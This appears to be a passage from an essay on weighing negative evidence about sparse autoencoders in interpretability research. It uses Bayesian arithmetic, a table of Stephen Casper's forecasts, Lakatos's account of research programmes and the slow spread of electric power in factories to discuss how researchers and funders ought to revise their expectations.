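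Which estimate to revise also depends on the kind of loss. Marks separates losses that count against SAEs from losses that count against interpretability in general. In the hidden-objective audit, ordinary semantic search through the training data was a good baseline. He thinks this lowers the value of looking inside models at all, because it shows that people can do more without it. He also counts most wins by linear probes against interpretability in general, since a probe used only as a classifier gives no insight into the model.

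How much someone should revise an estimate depends on what they hoped the tool would do. Marks had long thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague, approximate version should be useful already, and he regarded sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a sophisticated way of clustering activations. So their gaps and distortions gave him little reason to change his mind. He granted that people who had counted on a complete and accurate list of features probably needed to revise their estimates substantially.

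### Counting the same evidence twice

Several negative results are stronger evidence than one only to the extent that they could have differed from one another. In the original example, failure is three times as likely if the researcher was wrong. One failure lowers her estimate from 0.6 to 0.33, and a second, fully independent failure lowers it to 0.14. If the second study was bound to repeat the first result, her estimate stays at 0.33.

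Real cases lie in between. Suppose there is an even chance that the second study simply inherits the first one's result. The chance that it also fails is then

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if she was right

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if she was wrong

and her estimate falls to about 0.25.

The best-known negative studies of SAEs overlap considerably in people and models. Kantamneni et al. and Smith et al. share two authors, and a third researcher, Arthur Conmy, worked on both the harmful-request experiment and the unlearning study. All three studies and the steering benchmark AxBench relied mainly on Gemma models. The four papers covered three different uses, but they still count as fewer than four independent tests.

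The failed tasks and known flaws that together changed Nanda's mind overlap too. If absorption is part of why a probe fails, counting the flaw and the failure as separate evidence counts some of it twice.

Unpublished results also distort the count. Suppose researchers run 20 tests of a tool and 4 succeed. If they publish every success and a quarter of the failures, readers see 4 of each and conclude that the tool works half the time. Smith and colleagues did not think their results were a good fit for a paper and released them as informal notes. A participant in the discussion recalled finding in 2023 that the difference between class averages works well for both detecting and steering, while linear probe directions work poorly for steering. Those results appeared only as one figure in a larger paper. Had they been better known, later studies of SAEs might have started with a stronger baseline.

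The bias toward publishing successes can reverse once opinion turns against a tool. LessWrong, the forum that hosted the notes, promoted them partly because they reported negative results, and researchers who notice this may become more willing to publish failures than modest successes.

Critics, like advocates, can choose their tasks after the fact, picking one at which the tool was bound to fail. Smith and colleagues guarded against this by choosing beforehand a task on which they thought SAEs might have an edge, which made failure more informative. They later became less confident in their reason for expecting the edge, and that makes the failure less informative. They may well be right to have changed their view, but an outsider can't tell how much of the change is hindsight unless they wrote down a probability beforehand.

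### Ten forecasts made in advance

On 5 May 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten forecasts, with probabilities, of what Anthropic's next sparse autoencoder (SAE) paper would contain. After the paper, on Claude 3 Sonnet, came out, he judged in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May* (Casper, 2024) that the first three had come true and the other seven had not. The probabilities are listed in a question on the prediction-market site Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

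| What the paper would contain | Forecast | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| People judging whether the inputs that activate an entry look coherent | 99% | yes |
| Changing the model's behaviour through hand-picked entries | 95% | yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | yes |
| Fine-tuning through the SAE that beats methods such as LoRA | 20% | no |
| Removing unforeseen abilities by running the model through the SAE | 20% | no |
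| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data | 25% | no |
| Finding and fixing a fault absent from that data | 5% | no |
| Detecting unusual inputs by their high reconstruction error | 15% | no |
| Training the model to withstand disturbances to the SAE's code | 10% | no |
| Making arbitrary edits that nobody chose by looking at the entries | 5% | no |

Casper gave the paper 1 − *p* points for each thing it did that he had forecast with probability *p*, and subtracted *p* points for each thing it did not do. The total is the number of things done minus the sum of the probabilities:

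3 − 3.74 = −0.74

The negative total means that the paper did less than he had expected. His forecasting was still good, because everything he thought more likely than not happened and nothing else did.

A shortfall of 0.74 is small. If the seven unfulfilled forecasts were independent, the chance that none would come true was

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.33

by Casper's own numbers. A pessimist who gave each of them 2% would have put the chance of none at 0.87. Someone who started out undecided between the two should afterwards have given Casper's view about 28%. That is a real change but not a dramatic one, and it would be smaller if the seven tended to succeed or fail together, as they probably would.

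Casper's main complaint, that the paper relied on hand-picked examples, doesn't depend on the score. He wanted researchers to start from a fixed list of edits, such as one from earlier work on editing models, make those edits with SAEs, and compare the results with those of existing methods. He admitted that a fair comparison would be hard to design, because SAEs need so much computing before the first edit. One reader thought he undervalued the paper's evidence that the method worked on a large model, since independent researchers could run many of the missing experiments but couldn't run the large-model one.

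A weakness of the forecasts is that they covered only one paper and set no date. A company can spread its results over several papers or hold some back. The Manifold question, which did have a deadline, was whether at least eight of the ten would be achieved publicly by 26 May 2025 on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. Its creator resolved it to "no" by presuming that answer and inviting objections, rather than by searching for evidence. A "yes" would have required at least five of the seven harder items, so even most optimists should have expected "no", and the outcome is only weak evidence against them.

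### When another "not yet" is legitimate

After a failure, an advocate can always say that something else was missing. Sometimes this is true, and Olah made a serious attempt to identify what was missing by naming five further hurdles. But it is a mistake to return to the original estimate each time, as if the earlier failures had not happened.

Suppose three tools have arrived in turn, advocates presented each as the last one needed, and none brought progress. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough formula for cases where little else is known, puts the chance of success next time at

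(past successes + 1) / (past attempts + 2) = 1/5

The formula treats all attempts alike, so specific knowledge about the next tool can justify a higher or lower estimate. The estimate also depends on how many advances are still needed. If a direction needs five more, each with an independent chance of 0.8, the chance of getting all five is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. The outlook is much better if each advance would bring some progress on its own, as Olah expected.

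The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied when scientists may reasonably keep a theory that seems to have failed. He divided a research programme into a core, which its members keep, and a "protective belt" of further claims, which they may change. In Darwinism, the example given in the lecture slides *Lakatos Laudan Feyerabend*, evolution by natural selection belongs to the core and claims about the mechanism of inheritance belong to the belt. A programme is progressive if changes to its belt lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain away what has already gone wrong.

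For SAEs, the core is roughly the claim that a model's activations break down into features people can understand. Claims about dictionary size and training data belong to the belt. Smith and colleagues tested one such claim by training SAEs on conversations, which helped but not enough. They also considered whether the existing dictionary entries left no room for new concepts, so they reset some of them. To check whether the SAE needed to see prompts like those in the task, they added the task's own prompts to the training data. Neither change made a clear difference to the probes. All three ideas were reasonable versions of "not yet" because each could fail a test, as the last two did.

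Changing a definition can be reasonable too. In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Olah recommended another work by Lakatos, *Proofs and Refutations*, for its account of how definitions improve as understanding grows. Researchers can improve the definition of "feature" without weakening a test of SAEs, as long as the task and the standard of success stay fixed.

Lakatos's standard lacks a time limit. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that a degenerating programme may always recover, so without a limit the standard never requires anyone to abandon one (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imre Lakatos*, closing section). Bayes' rule also needs a time limit, because the chance of progress "by now" has no value until someone specifies how long progress should take.

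An advocate who says "not yet" again is therefore worth taking seriously if they name the next obstacle, predict something that people would not otherwise expect, and set a date. Someone who says only that "SAEs will work once they are better" has done none of this. They could instead say that absorption is the main obstacle for SAE probes, and that a design with half as much absorption will close most of the gap to dense probes on a named task within 18 months. If absorption falls and the gap remains, absorption was not the main obstacle. Delisle and Tan's repair for massive activations allowed a test of this kind, and probe accuracy barely changed.

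### A case where waiting was right

A date that is too early can also mislead. The economic historian Paul David (1989) wrote that people in 1900 might have seen electric dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics", echoing the economist Robert Solow's remark about computers two years earlier. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) used the comparison to argue that slow gains from a major invention are not new.

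Edison opened his first central power stations in 1881. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and did not pass half until around the 1920s. Devine (1983) puts their share at about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor. Productivity took just as long to respond. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to labour and capital for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year.

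The main reason for the delay was the design of existing factories. In a steam-powered plant, one engine drove all the machines through overhead shafts and belts. Owners at first used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafting, with each motor driving a group of machines. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Builders could then leave out the heavy shafts, put the whole factory on one floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work. A change in one department also no longer stopped the rest. But scrapping serviceable plants for this made no sense, and many firms made the change only when they built new ones in the 1920s.

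The end of mass immigration from Europe also contributed to the surge, and David and Wright give it as much attention as electricity. After immigration fell, industrial wages rose relative to other prices, to between 50% and 70% above their level of a decade earlier. Employers became more selective and workers changed jobs less often. The new factories needed a reliable workforce, so electrification and the changes in the labor market reinforced each other.

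An observer in 1900 who understood all this would have expected little by then. Suppose she gave visible gains a chance of 0.1 if electricity was going to transform industry and 0.05 if it wasn't. Seeing none would have lowered her estimate that it would do so from 0.6 to only 0.59. She could also have watched for signs that would appear before the gains. The share of electric power roughly doubled between 1899 and 1904. Its real price fell by 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, 6.8% a year over the following decade, and about 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Cheaper power clearly lowers a factory's costs, whereas better reconstruction by SAEs had no such clear link to practical tasks.

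David offered the comparison as a reason for cautious optimism about computers. He listed three explanations that economists gave for the missing productivity: the statistics failed to measure it, enthusiasts had oversold the technology, or the transition was slow. Defenders and critics of SAEs can choose among similar explanations. For example, classification tests may overlook what SAEs contribute to discovery. David favoured the slow transition, but he warned that it might never pay off and that some of the effort would go into "blind alleys" that people later abandon.

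Such failures make electrification a biased example, since people argue for patience by citing technologies that eventually succeeded, not ones that were abandoned. The length of its delay doesn't necessarily apply to other technologies either. The economist Jack Triplett objected that computer prices had fallen so much faster than electricity prices that electrification's timescale was a poor guide to that of computers. David answered that electricity prices, too, had fallen slowly at first and much faster later.

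The more important difference for SAEs is that researchers could use them without first rebuilding anything like a factory. Once someone released a dictionary, others could try it on a task straight away. A long delay is plausible when people can identify something slow that has to happen first, such as replacing old buildings or, for debate, training models as debaters.

### From an estimate to a decision

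Even a correct estimate doesn't settle what to fund, because a direction with a low chance of success can deserve more money than one with a high chance.

One reason is neglectedness, or how much a direction lacks people and money. Suppose an additional researcher's contribution is proportional to the chance that the direction is sound, divided by the number of people already working on it. With a chance of 0.54 and 100 researchers, one more adds 0.0054 units. With a chance of 0.33 and 10 researchers, one more adds 0.033 units, about six times as much. Smith and colleagues made this kind of judgment when they said the field had over-invested in SAEs.

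The size of the benefit also matters, and people value different successes. Marks attributes perhaps 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovering problems that nobody anticipated. He thinks most of the rest comes from overseeing a model's reasoning when no data can isolate the part that matters, such as whether the model is reporting what it believes or what it thinks a person believes. Someone who cares mainly about discovery could agree with him on every probability and still fund different projects.

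A decisive test has a value of its own, which the earlier example can illustrate. After the failure, the chance that the direction was sound stood at 0.59. Suppose a full programme, including work on a better tool, costs 5 units and returns 10 if the direction is sound and nothing otherwise. Funding it at once has an expected gain of

0.59 × 10 − 5 = 0.9

A funder could first pay for the test with a supervised dictionary and go ahead only if it succeeds. The test has a 55% chance of success, which would raise the chance of a sound direction to 0.85, so the expected gain is

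0.55 × (0.85 × 10 − 5) ≈ 1.9

before the cost of the test. It is therefore worth paying up to about 1 unit for the test, a fifth of the cost of the programme. If the programme cost only 2 units, the test would be worth nothing for this decision, because even after a bad result the expected return of 2.7 would exceed the cost.

A good test can remain useful after a tool fails it. Smith and colleagues chose a practical task partly because, if SAEs failed at it, they could still use it to measure later SAEs. Other researchers had already reused the unlearning experiment by Farrell and colleagues in this way, turning its set-up into one of the tests in SAEBench.
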